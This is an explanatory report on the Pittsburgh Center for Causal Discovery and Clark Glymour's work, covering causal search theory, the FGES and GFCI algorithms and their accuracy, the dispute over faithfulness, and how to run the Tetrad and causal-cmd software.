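# Clark Glymour and the Pitt–CMU Center for Causal Discovery

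## What was the Center for Causal Discovery, and what was Glymour's part in it?

The Center for Causal Discovery was a research center in Pittsburgh that developed computer programs for finding causes in biomedical data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded it with an $11 million grant from 2014 to 2018. Gregory Cooper, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Pittsburgh, directed it. Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, led Carnegie Mellon University's part of the work.

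Causal discovery means working out which variables influence which others from data on how they vary, often without an experiment. It differs from prediction. A program can learn to predict lung cancer from yellow fingers, but bleaching the fingers will not prevent the disease. In *Glymour and Cooper's new book*, Murphy (1998) passed on to colleagues a description of the book that makes the same distinction, between predicting some features of a system from other features and predicting what will change if somebody intervenes.

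On his university web page, *Clark Glymour*, Glymour writes that he worked in the 1970s on general relativity and on how evidence confirms scientific theories, then turned in the 1980s to automated ways of finding causal explanations in the social sciences. By 1990 he and two former students, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, had worked out a causal reading of Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Their book *Causation, Prediction, and Search* came out in 1993. Glymour was already working with Cooper in the 1990s. They and thirteen others wrote a 1997 comparison of machine-learning methods for predicting deaths from pneumonia, and in 1999 the two edited the volume that Murphy had advertised, *Computation, Causation, and Discovery*.

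### The grant and the partners

The center's money came from Big Data to Knowledge (BD2K), an NIH program to help biomedical researchers use the very large data sets they had begun to collect. NIH started funding 12 BD2K centers in September 2014, at about $2.7 million a year each, according to slides from the Center for Causal Discovery's *Scientific Catalysts Program Kickoff Meeting* (2015). The Pittsburgh grant, U54HG008540, ran from 29 September 2014 to 31 August 2018, according to Grantome, a website that reproduces NIH grant records. The applicants argued that 25 years of research had produced good general methods of causal discovery, but that biomedical scientists could not easily obtain or use them and that the software was too slow for big data.

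They had applied as the Center for Causal Modeling and Discovery of Biomedical Knowledge from Big Data, and both universities announced the award in October 2014 under shortened forms of that name. By February 2015 Glymour was using the name "Center for Causal Discovery". NIH kept the full title on the grant.

The University of Pittsburgh's partners in the Center were Carnegie Mellon, Yale University and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which Pitt and Carnegie Mellon share. Pitt's *Pitt Gets $11 Million from NIH to Lead Center of Excellence* (2014) also lists the California Institute of Technology, Rutgers, the University of North Carolina and the University of Crete as collaborators. The Center had no building of its own. In the Pitt Chronicle's *Q&A with Director of Center for Causal Discovery, Gregory Cooper*, Cooper counted more than 50 scientists working for it full-time or part-time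 in several departments.

The center had three aims. The first was to gather the best existing methods in one place and develop new ones. The second was to try the methods on three biomedical problems: the cell signals that drive cancer, the molecular basis of lung disease, and the functional connections within the brain. These projects were meant both to test the methods and to find out what they still lacked. The third aim was to get the methods into wide use through free software and teaching.

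Scheines directed the center's main teaching effort, a free summer course at Carnegie Mellon. The center closed registration for the first course, in June 2015, at 75 people (Center for Causal Discovery, 2015). Students needed basic statistics but no experience with causal graphs, and they brought laptops and, if they had any, their own data. The following year's course led into a "datathon", where participants analyzed their own data and competed for prizes (Center for Causal Discovery, *Causal Discovery from Biomedical Data*, 2016). Glymour was still teaching in June 2018, when the center listed him for the session on brain imaging (Center for Causal Discovery, 2018).

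By then NIH was winding BD2K down. The University of Miami's *NIH Big Data to Knowledge (BD2K) Grant* mentions an early projection of $656 million through 2020, if funds allowed. From 2014 to 2017 NIH put $200 million into the program's awards. In May 2017 the *Notice of Expiration of NOT-EB-16-008* told applicants that NIH was canceling BD2K's earlier funding opportunities to make way for a new data strategy. By December 2018 NIH's *Program Snapshot* described the existing awards as continuing only to their end dates. Grantome lists the Center's fourth yearly award as $2.2 million for the period to April 2018. The grant as a whole ended that August and seems not to have been renewed.

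### Glymour's position

The two universities described Glymour's role differently on the day they announced the grant. Carnegie Mellon, in *Carnegie Mellon Philosophy Department Partners With Pitt To Maximize Data Science* (2014), named him and Cooper as principal investigators and said that he and Nicholas Nystrom of the supercomputing center would lead the teams developing and implementing the algorithms. The University of Pittsburgh named Cooper as director and Jeremy Berg and Ivet Bahar, both of Pittsburgh, as co-directors. It described Glymour as the leader of Carnegie Mellon's philosophers, and described Nystrom's job more narrowly, as making the tools run well on supercomputers. The Center's slides from April 2015 list Bahar, Berg and Cooper as the principal investigators.

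NIH's documents support the Pittsburgh version. The grant abstract on Grantome provides for three principal investigators but doesn't name them. NIH's *BD2K Wow Stories* (February 2017), a report to the agency, names Cooper as project director and Bahar as the other principal investigator, and leaves Glymour out. The staff list on the Center for Causal Discovery's *Project Manager* page probably explains the discrepancy. It gives Cooper and Bahar the title "PD/PI", NIH's abbreviation for the people formally responsible for a grant, and Glymour the title "PI, CMU Leader". He was most likely principal investigator for Carnegie Mellon's share, not for the grant as a whole.

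His role was larger than that title suggests. He and Cooper led both the research component and the algorithms group. He also sat on the executive committee and ran the brain project, while Xinghua Lu ran the cancer project and Panagiotis Benos the one on lung disease. In Carnegie Mellon's announcement, he said that "the very idea of computerized aids for causal inference has been controversial" and that the award ought to make it less so.

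### The quarrel with Fisher

In a February 2015 lecture on the Center's program, *Causal Discovery by Computer*, Glymour traced the controversy to Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who helped found modern experimental design. Fisher held that people can discover causes only through experiments. Glymour staged an imaginary conversation in which two other speakers, evidently Newton and Darwin, object that this would rule out discovering the cause of the tides and the origin of species.

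Smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, and Fisher saw three possible explanations: early, undetected cancers might cause people to smoke, genes might cause both the smoking and the cancer, or smoking might cause cancer. Each would produce the same association, so the association can't show which is correct. Fisher thought this was true of associations in general.

Glymour replied that it holds for two variables but often fails for more. Explaining why requires a few definitions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as when an experimenter assigns a treatment by coin toss. If X causes Y, then setting X changes how Y is distributed, while setting Y leaves X as it was and cuts Y off from its usual cause. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that some intervention on X would change Y with the other variables held fixed. In the graphs here, no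 chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

Two assumptions connect a graph with data. Under one of them, the Markov condition, a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of every variable that is not its effect. For example, if X influences Z only through Y, someone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X. Glymour presented this as a generalization of what experimenters already rely on. They randomize a treatment because they expect that to remove any association due to common causes, and they compare patients of the same age because they expect that to remove any association due to age.

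The other assumption, faithfulness, is that all independencies in the population follow from the causal graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. It would fail if a drug raised blood pressure by one route and lowered it by exactly as much by another. The drug and blood pressure would then look unrelated, even though the drug affects blood pressure by both routes.

If three variables are linked X to Y and Y to Z, the arrows can run X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, or X ← Y → Z. All three graphs imply that X and Z are associated but become independent once Y is known. They form an equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same independencies and so can't be distinguished by patterns of independence.

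In the arrangement X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z start out independent and become associated once Y is known. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but if a car will not start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely. This asymmetry lets a search program put directions on some arrows. There is no such asymmetry with only two variables, so Fisher was right about that case. Carnegie Mellon University summarizes its philosophers' work on causation in the same way, saying that dependence cannot settle the causal relation between two variables but can, under plausible assumptions, settle some relations among three or more.

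### Two worked examples

Glymour's first example adds two variables to Fisher's pair: whether a person's parents smoked, and the person's job. He then asked his audience to suppose that the data looked like this:

- Parents' smoking and smoking are associated.
- Smoking and cancer are associated.
- Job and cancer are associated.
- Parents' smoking and cancer are not associated.
- Job is associated with neither parents' smoking nor smoking.

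The data are invented, and smoking does cause lung cancer. But if a real population looked like this, Fisher's three explanations would no longer be equally well supported.

If smoking caused cancer in this population, parents' smoking would be associated with the child's cancer, because it is associated with the child's smoking. This would hold whatever the reason that parents and children smoke alike. There is no such association, which rules out that explanation. If cancer caused smoking, job would be associated with smoking, because it is associated with cancer, but it is not. Yet smoking and cancer are associated, so something must influence both. It cannot be parents' smoking, which is not associated with cancer, or job, which is not associated with smoking. The remaining explanation is an unmeasured common cause, a variable missing from the data that influences both smoking and cancer.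 Glymour had labeled it "Genes" in the graph behind the example.

Faithfulness is needed to rule out the first two explanations, since otherwise the association might be missing only because a second causal route canceled it. The last step needs the Markov condition, because without it smoking and cancer could be associated for no causal reason. The result favors one of Fisher's own alternatives to the claim that smoking causes cancer, but it does not support his argument that associations could never show which of the three explanations was right.

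The second example ends in a positive finding of cause. Its variables are just X, Y, Z and R, and the supposed data are these:

- X and Y are not associated.
- Z is associated with both X and Y.
- X and Y become associated once Z has a fixed value.
- X, Y and Z are all associated with R.
- Once Z is fixed, neither X nor Y is associated with R.

Y is associated with Z, so if Z caused X, Y would also be associated with X. Y is not associated with X, so Z does not cause X. By the same reasoning, Z does not cause Y. The arrows from X and Y therefore point into Z, as in the example of the car that will not start, and we would expect the third item on the list as a result.

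If R caused Z, or if a hidden variable caused both and Z did not act on R, then an arrow from X would meet an arrow from R or the hidden variable at Z. X and R would be associated through Z only when Z was held fixed. In the data, however, X and R are associated at first, and the association disappears when Z is held fixed, so Z causes R.

Z and R cannot also have a hidden common cause. If they did, fixing Z would create an association between X and the hidden cause, and through it between X and R, which the last item on the list rules out. So Z causes R, and the association between them reflects only that effect. Researchers usually randomize Z to establish this. The pattern does not show whether X causes Z or merely shares an unrecorded cause with it.

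### Search as estimation

Both conclusions depend on assumptions that the data do not prove. Glymour argued that the same is true of every statistical estimate. Someone who estimates an average assumes something about how the sample was collected, and often about the shape of the distribution. Causal search estimates a graph instead of a number. If A and C are independent, each is associated with B, and A and C become associated given B, then the estimate is that A and C both cause B, provided that no common causes are missing from the data.

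Glymour wanted causal search methods to meet the standards that statisticians apply to any other estimator. Under stated assumptions, the methods should converge on the truth as data accumulate. Their error rates in samples of realistic size should be known, the assumptions should be testable, and small violations of them should not ruin the result. He acknowledged that ordinary estimation concerns only the probability distribution that the data came from, while causal estimation also concerns the distributions that would result from interventions.

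Glymour also thought that multiple regression was worse than its reputation. Twentieth-century researchers usually used this method, which the statistician George Udny Yule had championed, when they had to draw causal conclusions without an experiment. Suppose that X has no influence on Z and shares no cause with it, but that one unmeasured variable influences X and Y and another influences Y and Z. A regression of Z on X and Y holds Y fixed. Because Y is a common effect of the two unmeasured variables, holding it fixed creates an association between them, so controlling for Y makes X appear to affect Z when it does not. According to Glymour, the statistician Terry Speed still held that people should use only regression, even though better search methods may exist.

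This seems right as a reply to Fisher's argument in principle, but the assumptions may not hold in a particular set of biomedical data. The standard guarantee that Glymour cited requires the Markov condition, faithfulness, a graph without loops, independent samples from one population, and no unrecorded common causes. Living cells have many feedback loops, and no data set records everything that matters. Other guarantees relax some of these conditions (the first example ends by finding an unrecorded cause), but they usually give a less complete graph. One contributor to *Causality in digital medicine* described stricter limits than Glymour did, writing that observation alone identifies a causal network only in part, and only under strong assumptions, so a full understanding requires data from deliberate interventions.

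Glymour still saw a role for experiments. On the last slide of his lecture, he set the Center what he called "the big task for big data," which was to show that researchers can use big biomedical data to discover new and important causal relations that experiments can confirm.

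## How do the Center's algorithms search for causes, and how accurate are they?

Glymour's two examples have only four variables each, so a reader can work through them by hand. Four variables allow 543 causal graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, so a program for large data sets cannot examine every graph. The Center's main program, Fast Greedy Equivalence Search (FGES), builds a graph one link at a time. Joseph Ramsey, Madelyn Glymour, Ruben Sanchez-Romero and Clark Glymour, all of Carnegie Mellon, published it in *A million variables and more* (2016). FGES is a faster version of Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), which Christopher Meek proposed in the 1990s and David Chickering developed in 2002.

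### How FGES builds a graph

FGES starts with no links. It calculates how much each possible link would improve a score, adds the best one, and repeats this until no addition helps. Then it removes links in the same way until no removal helps.

FGES has a removal phase because a link added early can later become unnecessary. Suppose that A influences D only through three intermediate variables, each of which has a correlation of 0.6 with A and an effect of 0.4 on D. The correlation between A and D is then 3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.72, while each intermediate's correlation with D is only about 0.69. FGES would therefore link A to D first. Once it has linked all three intermediates to D, the link between A and D is no longer needed to explain their correlation, and the program can remove it.

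Throughout the search, FGES tracks an equivalence class rather than a single graph. It puts an arrowhead on a link only if the link points the same way in every graph in the class. It therefore draws the chain X → Y → Z as two plain lines but keeps the arrows in X → Y ← Z. Those arrows can determine the direction of links further along, as they did for Z and R in Glymour's second example.

### The score

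For continuous data the program uses a version of the BIC score, which rewards fit and penalizes complexity. For one variable and its proposed direct causes, the score is

BIC = 2L − c·k·ln n

L is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the proposed causes predict the variable more closely. Here k is the number of proposed causes plus one, n is the number of cases, and c is the penalty discount, which the user sets. A graph's score is the sum of its variables' scores.

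The formula gives a simple rule for the first link. If relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), L equals −(n/2)·ln s² plus a constant, where s² is the variance left unexplained. A cause with correlation r leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance unexplained, so adding it raises 2L by −n·ln(1 − r²). It also raises k by one, which costs c·ln n. FGES will therefore consider the link only if

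−n·ln(1 − r²) > c·ln n

With 1,000 cases and c = 1, the correlation must exceed about 0.083. With c = 4, it must exceed about 0.165.

The higher threshold matters because unrelated variables correlate slightly by chance. In a sample of 1,000, about 0.9% of unrelated pairs have a correlation above 0.083. A data set with 1,000 variables has about 500,000 pairs, so more than 4,000 of them could exceed that threshold by chance. Only roughly one unrelated pair in 6.5 million has a correlation above 0.165. However, the higher threshold also makes the program miss real links that are weak.

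### What made the search fast

*Scaling up Greedy Causal Search for Continuous Variables* (Ramsey, 2015) reports that Carnegie Mellon's programs could previously handle about 5,000 variables, and that took days. The programs spent much of that time recalculating the same scores. A new link between X and Y changes only the scores of possible links that involve X or Y, so FGES stores the rest in a sorted list. It also divides the work among processors, which helps most at the start, when it must score every pair of variables. Later steps depend on one another, and Ramsey found that they kept only four to six processors busy on a 40-processor machine. Raising the penalty also saves time, because a graph with fewer links takes fewer steps to build.

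The last change is to assume that two uncorrelated variables have no direct link, though users can switch this assumption off. It fails when effects along two paths cancel. Suppose A influences D both directly and through the chain A → B → C → D, with equal and opposite effects. A and D are then uncorrelated, so FGES leaves out the real link between them. Without the assumption, it would find the link, given enough data, because A and D are associated once C is held fixed.

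This shortcut made an early version of the program about five times faster on a laptop. In the 2016 tests, with 30,000 variables and 60,000 links, it cut the running time from 8.9 to 3.4 minutes and barely changed accuracy. With 30,000 links, it had almost no effect on running time or accuracy.

Ramsey and colleagues also wrote a version for studying a single variable. It looks for that variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about it. The program collects every variable correlated with the target and every variable correlated with those, searches only among them, and trims the result. In a single trial on simulated data with a million variables, it took 43 seconds, compared with 11 hours for the full graph, and found two correct links and missed one.

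### Accuracy in simulations

To measure accuracy, the same team generated random graphs, simulated 1,000 cases from each, and compared FGES's output with the true equivalence class. The continuous data came from linear equations with Gaussian noise, and the penalty discount was 4. The discrete variables had three values each, and the program scored them with BDeu instead. In the table, arrowhead precision is the share of reported arrows that also appear in the true equivalence class.

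| Data | Variables | Links | Adjacency precision | Adjacency recall | Arrowhead precision | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | 1,000 | 1,000 | 98.9% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 1.2 s |
| Continuous | 30,000 | 30,000 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 53.5 s |
| Continuous | 30,000 | 60,000 | 99.8% | 86.7% | 99.2% | 3.4 min |
| Continuous | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 83.1% | 11.0 h |
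| Discrete | 30,000 | 30,000 | 99.96% | 72.2% | 92.5% | 2.6 min |
| Discrete | 30,000 | 60,000 | 99.97% | 45.9% | 86.4% | 3.2 min |

The million-variable result comes from one run on 120 processors. FGES found about 948,000 of the million links but also reported roughly 60,000 that did not exist, and about one arrow in six was wrong.

Chance correlations can account for most of the false links. A million variables form about 500 billion pairs. At a rate of one in 6.5 million, about 75,000 unrelated pairs would pass the 0.165 threshold, close to the number of false links. The same calculation for 30,000 variables gives about 70 false links, close to the 65 or so implied by the reported precision. A penalty that works well for thousands of variables is therefore too low for a million.

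With discrete data, the program added very few false links but missed many real ones, and in the denser graphs it missed more than half. Ramsey and colleagues attributed the missed links to the small samples. If a variable and its three direct causes each have three possible values, the causes' values can combine in 27 ways, so a sample of 1,000 cases has an average of about 37 for each combination.

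The Center advertised a better result for a million variables in 2016, when Danks, Ramsey and colleagues reported a precision of more than 98% in under 18 hours in *Fast, Accurate Causal Search Algorithms from the Center for Causal Discovery (CCD)*. Those figures match a run in Ramsey's 2015 preprint, which took 17.8 hours on 40 processors and had an adjacency precision of 99.0% and a recall of 93.4%. Ramsey had raised the penalty discount to 8 for that run. By the formula above, this raises the threshold to about 0.23, where chance would produce practically no false links even among 500 billion pairs.

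The preprint's other runs support this explanation. They used a penalty discount of 4, and their arrowhead precision fell from 97.5% with 100,000 variables to 89.0% with 500,000. The later paper's 83.1% with a million variables continues that decline. The two runs with a million variables also used different versions of the code and different ranges of link strength, so the penalty discount may not account for the whole gap.

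Even graphs with high accuracy percentages contain some errors. *A million variables and more* does not guarantee that the search finds the best graph in a finite sample. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025), a paper on the same family of methods, notes that GES often fails to recover the true equivalence class.

### Unmeasured common causes and GFCI

FGES assumes that no common cause is missing from the data. When one is missing, the program adds false links. In Glymour's invented smoking data, an unrecorded variable influences both smoking and cancer, and neither causes the other. FGES can represent their association only by linking them. If it draws an arrow from smoking to cancer, the graph implies that parents' smoking is also associated with cancer, but in the data it is not. To fit the data, FGES must add another false link, from parents' smoking to cancer, that cancels the effect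 of the first. The shortcut about uncorrelated variables would block that extra link, but the graph would then fit the data less well.

The Center's remedy was Greedy Fast Causal Inference (GFCI), which combines FGES with Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an older method that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed. For each pair of variables that FGES linked, GFCI looks for a set of other variables that makes the pair independent when held fixed, and removes the link if it finds one. In the smoking example, it would remove the link between parents' smoking and cancer, which are independent when nothing is held fixed.

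GFCI then works out the directions of the remaining links from the tests that removed the others, and takes some directions from FGES. For the smoking data, these steps match Glymour's reasoning and lead to the same conclusion, that smoking and cancer have an unmeasured common cause. The Center for Causal Discovery's *Greedy Fast Causal Interference (GFCI) Algorithm for Discrete Variables* includes a practice data set of 7,500 simulated cases with the same structure, so users can check that the program finds the hidden cause.

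GFCI's output has four kinds of link:

- A → B means that A causes B, directly or through other variables, and B does not cause A. An unmeasured variable may also influence both.
- A ↔ B means that neither causes the other and an unmeasured variable influences both.
- A o→ B means that B does not cause A. Either A causes B, or an unmeasured variable influences both, or both are true.
- A o–o B means that the two are linked but the program cannot tell how.

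An arrowhead next to a variable means that the variable does not cause the one at the other end. A plain end, or tail, means that it does, and a circle means that the program cannot determine whether it does. The smoking data would give the graph `parents' smoking o→ smoking ↔ cancer ←o job`.

The Center tested GFCI on simulated discrete data with 1,000 recorded variables, 150 hidden ones, 2,000 links and 1,000 cases. Of the adjacencies GFCI reported, 96% were real, but it found only 37% of those that existed. It reported arrowheads correctly 89% of the time and tails 65% of the time, so about a third of its positive claims of causation were wrong even though the data met its assumptions. FCI alone did much worse, with 41% of arrowheads and 38% of tails correct. The Center cautioned that GFCI might do less well on real data.

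### The dispute over faithfulness

The main objection to such methods came from James Robins, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, published in the 1999 volume that Glymour and Cooper edited. They accepted that the methods converge on the truth under faithfulness, but argued that this guarantee implicitly assumes a reasonable chance that the variables have no unmeasured common cause.

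*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003), a later paper by Robins, Scheines and colleagues, with authors from both sides, gives a numerical example. Suppose smoking has an effect of 0.72 on a measure of disease, and a hidden trait has an effect of 0.9 on smoking and −0.8 on disease, with every variable standardized. The correlation between smoking and disease is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, although smoking does considerable harm.

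Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation but allows an effect of 0.75, which gives a correlation of 0.03. FGES with c = 1 would need about 10,000 cases to detect that correlation, and about 1.6 million if the effect were 0.723. At any sample size, FGES would miss the correlation if the cancellation were close enough to exact.

A method is pointwise consistent if, for any one true state of affairs, its errors become rare as data accumulate. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size is large enough to make errors rare in every state of affairs with an effect of a given size. Robins and colleagues proved that causal search can be pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent when unmeasured common causes are possible. This limit applies to any search method, whether it uses tests or scores, but not to randomized experiments. It also applies to the arrows in FGES's graphs,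 because unknown time order causes the same problem even when there are no unmeasured common causes.

The conclusion a researcher should draw from a missing association therefore depends on prior belief. Either smoking has no effect and nothing confounds it, or a confounder is present and the correlation happens to be close to zero. The chance of a coincidence that close is very roughly 1/√n for n cases, or 3% for 1,000. A researcher who gives "no confounding" a prior probability of one half will favor the first explanation, but one who gives it one in a thousand will be unable to tell whether smoking has an effect. Robins and Wasserman thought that working epidemiologists and economists were more like the second researcher, because there are so many possible confounders.

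Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson replied in the same volume. The 2003 paper defends search on the grounds that a researcher's prior need not change as the sample grows. If each possible graph has some fixed probability, misleading near-cancellations take up less and less of the total probability, and the method does converge. The paper also points out that ordinary statistical practice relies on faithfulness. Researchers who drop a variable because its regression coefficient is near zero are assuming that no cancellation is hiding its effect, and stepwise regression lacks uniform consistency too. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) showed that stronger versions of faithfulness, which in effect exclude near-cancellations as well as exact ones, restore uniform consistency.

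The two sides agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how common confounding is, which varies by subject. The objection seems strong for much biomedical data, where unrecorded influences are common. It is weaker against GFCI than against FGES, because GFCI needs only some pairs of variables to be free of hidden common causes.

The simulations cannot settle the matter, because the FGES tests were built to satisfy the assumptions. Every relevant variable was in the data, there were no loops, and each direct effect was between 0.5 and 1.5 in size. The tests do show how often the program errs in samples of 1,000, which the theorems do not. But that error rate is an average over random graphs of a kind the testers chose, while Robins and Wasserman were concerned with less favorable conditions. Ramsey and colleagues noted that biological networks tend to have a few variables with very many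 links, that recall falls as a variable's direct causes increase, and that the brain has both feedback and unrecorded common causes.

### Methods since the grant ended

The million-variable graph was also very sparse, averaging two links per variable. The *FGES* page in the manual for Tetrad, the group's software, lists very dense graphs among those on which FGES is less accurate. Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for very dense graphs, called BOSS, in *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs Using the Best Order Score*.

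BOSS searches over orderings of the variables. The graph is much easier to find from an ordering in which causes come before effects, because each variable's direct causes must be among the variables before it. BOSS moves each variable in turn to the position that gives the best score, and repeats this until no move improves the score.

On simulated brain-scan data with 200 variables and an average of ten links per variable, BOSS found 94% of the links and FGES found 60%. At least 97% of the links each algorithm reported were real, but BOSS got 96% of the directions right and FGES 70%. Andrews and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that BOSS does well because near-cancellations disturb it less. If they are right, this would partly answer the 1999 objection in practice. BOSS still cannot handle most kinds of unmeasured common cause. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (Ramsey,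 Andrews and Spirtes, October 2025) addresses that gap with BOSS-FCI, a version of GFCI that uses BOSS in place of FGES.

In *Scalable Causal Discovery from Recursive Nonlinear Data via Truncated Basis Function Scores* (2025), Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes also dealt with curved relations. If Y depends on the square of X, and X is spread evenly around zero, the two have no correlation, so a linear score gives no reason to link them. The new method replaces each continuous variable with several columns, such as x and (3x² − 1)/2, and applies the BIC score to those. The theory assumes that the effects of different causes add up without interacting. In simulations that broke this assumption, BOSS with the new score still often had an adjacency precision above 95% on graphs of 10 or 20 variables. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings for each case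 by comparing the output with the true graph, which someone with real data can't do.

They also tried the method on 244 records of weather and forest fires in Algeria. Formulas define the fire-danger indices, so the right answer is partly known. The program correctly found that the moisture of fine fuel feeds into an index of how fast fire spreads, which feeds into the overall fire index. It also drew an arrow backwards, from the overall index to one of the moisture codes that go into it.

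## What software did the Center provide, and how is it used?

The Center inherited one program, Tetrad, and built several others around it. Tetrad is a desktop application that Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines started in Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department. Ramsey and Andrews (2023), in *Py-Tetrad and RPy-Tetrad*, date its continuous development from the early 1990s, about twenty years before the grant. The Center's main addition is causal-cmd, which runs Tetrad's searches from a command line.

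### Tetrad and the tools around it

Tetrad's users do not need to write code. To run a search, they place a Data box and a Search box on the screen, join them with an arrow, load a file into the first and choose an algorithm in the second. *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (Andrews, Foraita and colleagues, 2021) takes epidemiologists through these steps. Tetrad checks the file before loading it and lists the rows with problems, such as missing values that the user has not labeled. It omits a case with a missing value only from the calculations that need that value. Users can also draw a graph, simulate data from it, and see how much of the graph a search recovers.

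The Center gave Tetrad a team of software engineers and new algorithms, including FGES and GFCI. Tetrad's *Contributors* page lists five developers from those years and describes Joseph Ramsey as the long-standing lead developer. *TETRAD* (2018), by Ramsey, Zhang and colleagues, including Glymour, presented the program to climate researchers, who also have to look for causes without experimental controls.

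The Center for Causal Discovery's *Welcome to CCD Docs* page lists eight tools, and only Tetrad and causal-cmd still have support. The Center no longer maintains its Causal Web App, which let people run searches on large-memory servers through a browser. The grant applicants had complained that biomedical scientists could not easily use causal discovery, and the web app was probably the most direct response.

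Related software can be used from Python, R or a web browser. The Center's py-causal made its searches available in Python, but it depends on an old version of Tetrad and was often hard to install. Ramsey and Andrews replaced it with py-tetrad, which gives access to all of Tetrad's code from Python and has a companion for the statistical language R. A separate Carnegie Mellon project under Kun Zhang produced causal-learn, which translates some of Tetrad's algorithms into Python, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *CausalMGM* (Ge, Raghu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Pittsburgh lung group's web tool, which handles data that mix measurements with categories. At its launch, the tool could not use background knowledge or allow for unmeasured common causes.

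A small number of medical researchers use these programs. *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found 72 medical studies that had applied causal discovery by May 2025. Of the 45 that named their software, 10 used Tetrad and 22 used R. Ten of the 72 studies used GFCI, the same number as used the older FCI.

### Running a search from the command line

causal-cmd suits people who want to run searches from a script or on a large machine. Gaudillo, Astrologo and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Bayesian Networks Software Packages for Structure and Parameter Learning*, recommend it for big data but consider it better for intermediate or advanced users than for beginners.

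The manual, the Center for Causal Discovery's *causal-cmd v1.10.x*, demonstrates the program on Retention.txt, a small file about colleges with 170 cases and 8 variables. This command runs FGES on it:

```
java -jar causal-cmd-1.10.0-jar-with-dependencies.jar
  --dataset Retention.txt --delimiter tab --data-type continuous
  --algorithm fges --score sem-bic-score
```

The user types the command as one line, though it is split here. The first line starts the program. The second gives the file name and specifies tab-separated columns and continuous variables. Other options for the variable type include `discrete` and `mixed`. The third line sets the search and the score, here the BIC score for linear relations.

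The program fills in everything else with default values and records them in its output file. In this run the penalty discount was 2, there was no resampling, and the shortcut that rules out direct links between uncorrelated variables was off. The search finished within a second and reported ten links:

| Link | Time tiers | Direction the tiers would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending per student — faculty salary | 1 and 1 | Either |
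| Spending per student — student-teacher ratio | 1 and 1 | Either |
| Test scores — class standing | 3 and 3 | Either |
| Spending per student — rejection rate | 1 and 2 | Spending → rejection rate |
| Faculty salary — acceptance rate | 1 and 2 | Salary → acceptance rate |
| Faculty salary — test scores | 1 and 3 | Salary → test scores |
| Spending per student — test scores | 1 and 3 | Spending → test scores |
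| Rejection rate — test scores | 2 and 3 | Rejection rate → test scores |
| Rejection rate — class standing | 2 and 3 | Rejection rate → class standing |
| Test scores — graduation rate | 3 and 4 | Test scores → graduation rate |

The second and third columns are not part of the output. They apply a time ordering that comes later in the manual.

FGES left all ten links undirected, printing each as `A --- B`. This means that one variable causes the other, but FGES could not determine which. That interpretation assumes, as FGES does, that no common cause is missing from the data. A count by hand gives 23 causal graphs that have these ten links and imply the same independencies. Each link points one way in some of these graphs and the other way in the rest, so the data are not enough to determine the direction of any link.

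The file also lists the graph's score, −5,181.6, which is useful only for comparing graphs of the same data under the same penalty.

### Telling the program what comes first

Users often know something about the direction of causes before they start. They can put this background knowledge in a text file and add `--knowledge` and the file's name to the command. The file can sort variables into time tiers, so that a variable in a later tier cannot cause one in an earlier tier. It can also forbid or require particular arrows. Some algorithms cannot use background knowledge, and Ramsey and Andrews note that Tetrad reports an error if the user chooses one of these.

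The manual's sample file puts spending, faculty salary and the student-teacher ratio in the first tier, the rejection and acceptance rates in the second, test scores and class standing in the third, and the graduation rate in the last. Seven of the ten links join variables from different tiers. If a second run produced the same ten links, those seven could point only from the earlier tier to the later one, as in the table.

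The user would supply those seven directions. The 170 cases would provide no more information about direction than before. A user who thought that high test scores attract more applicants, and so raise the rejection rate, would reverse the order of the two variables and get the opposite arrow.

However, a second run might not return the same links. Under the sample ordering, faculty salary and the rejection rate would both point into test scores, with no link between salary and the rejection rate. This arrangement, the same as in the example of the flat battery and the empty tank, implies different independencies from the graphs that FGES chose. None of the 23 graphs fits the time ordering. FGES would have to find another graph, perhaps by linking salary to the rejection rate or by dropping one of the links to test scores.

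The sample file also has lines that forbid an arrow from `x3` to `x4` and require one from `x1` to `x2`. The retention data have no variables with those names, so a user who copies the file should replace or delete these lines.

### Checking a result

The simplest check is to change the penalty with `--penaltyDiscount` and see which links remain. With 170 cases, a first link between two variables becomes a candidate in FGES at a correlation of about 0.17 when the penalty discount is 1, about 0.24 when it is 2, and about 0.34 when it is 4. A link that appears at only one setting deserves less trust than one that appears at all three. Tetrad's current manual explains how to try a range of settings systematically. It also describes a Markov Checker, which tests whether the independencies that a graph implies hold in the data.

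Users can also check a result by resampling. With `--numberResampling 100 --resamplingWithReplacement`, the program draws 100 new samples from the user's cases, searches each one, and combines the graphs. The second option lets a sample include the same case more than once. Without it, every sample drawn at the default sample size, 100% of the data, would contain exactly the original cases. The share of samples in which a link appears shows how much the link depends on a few cases.

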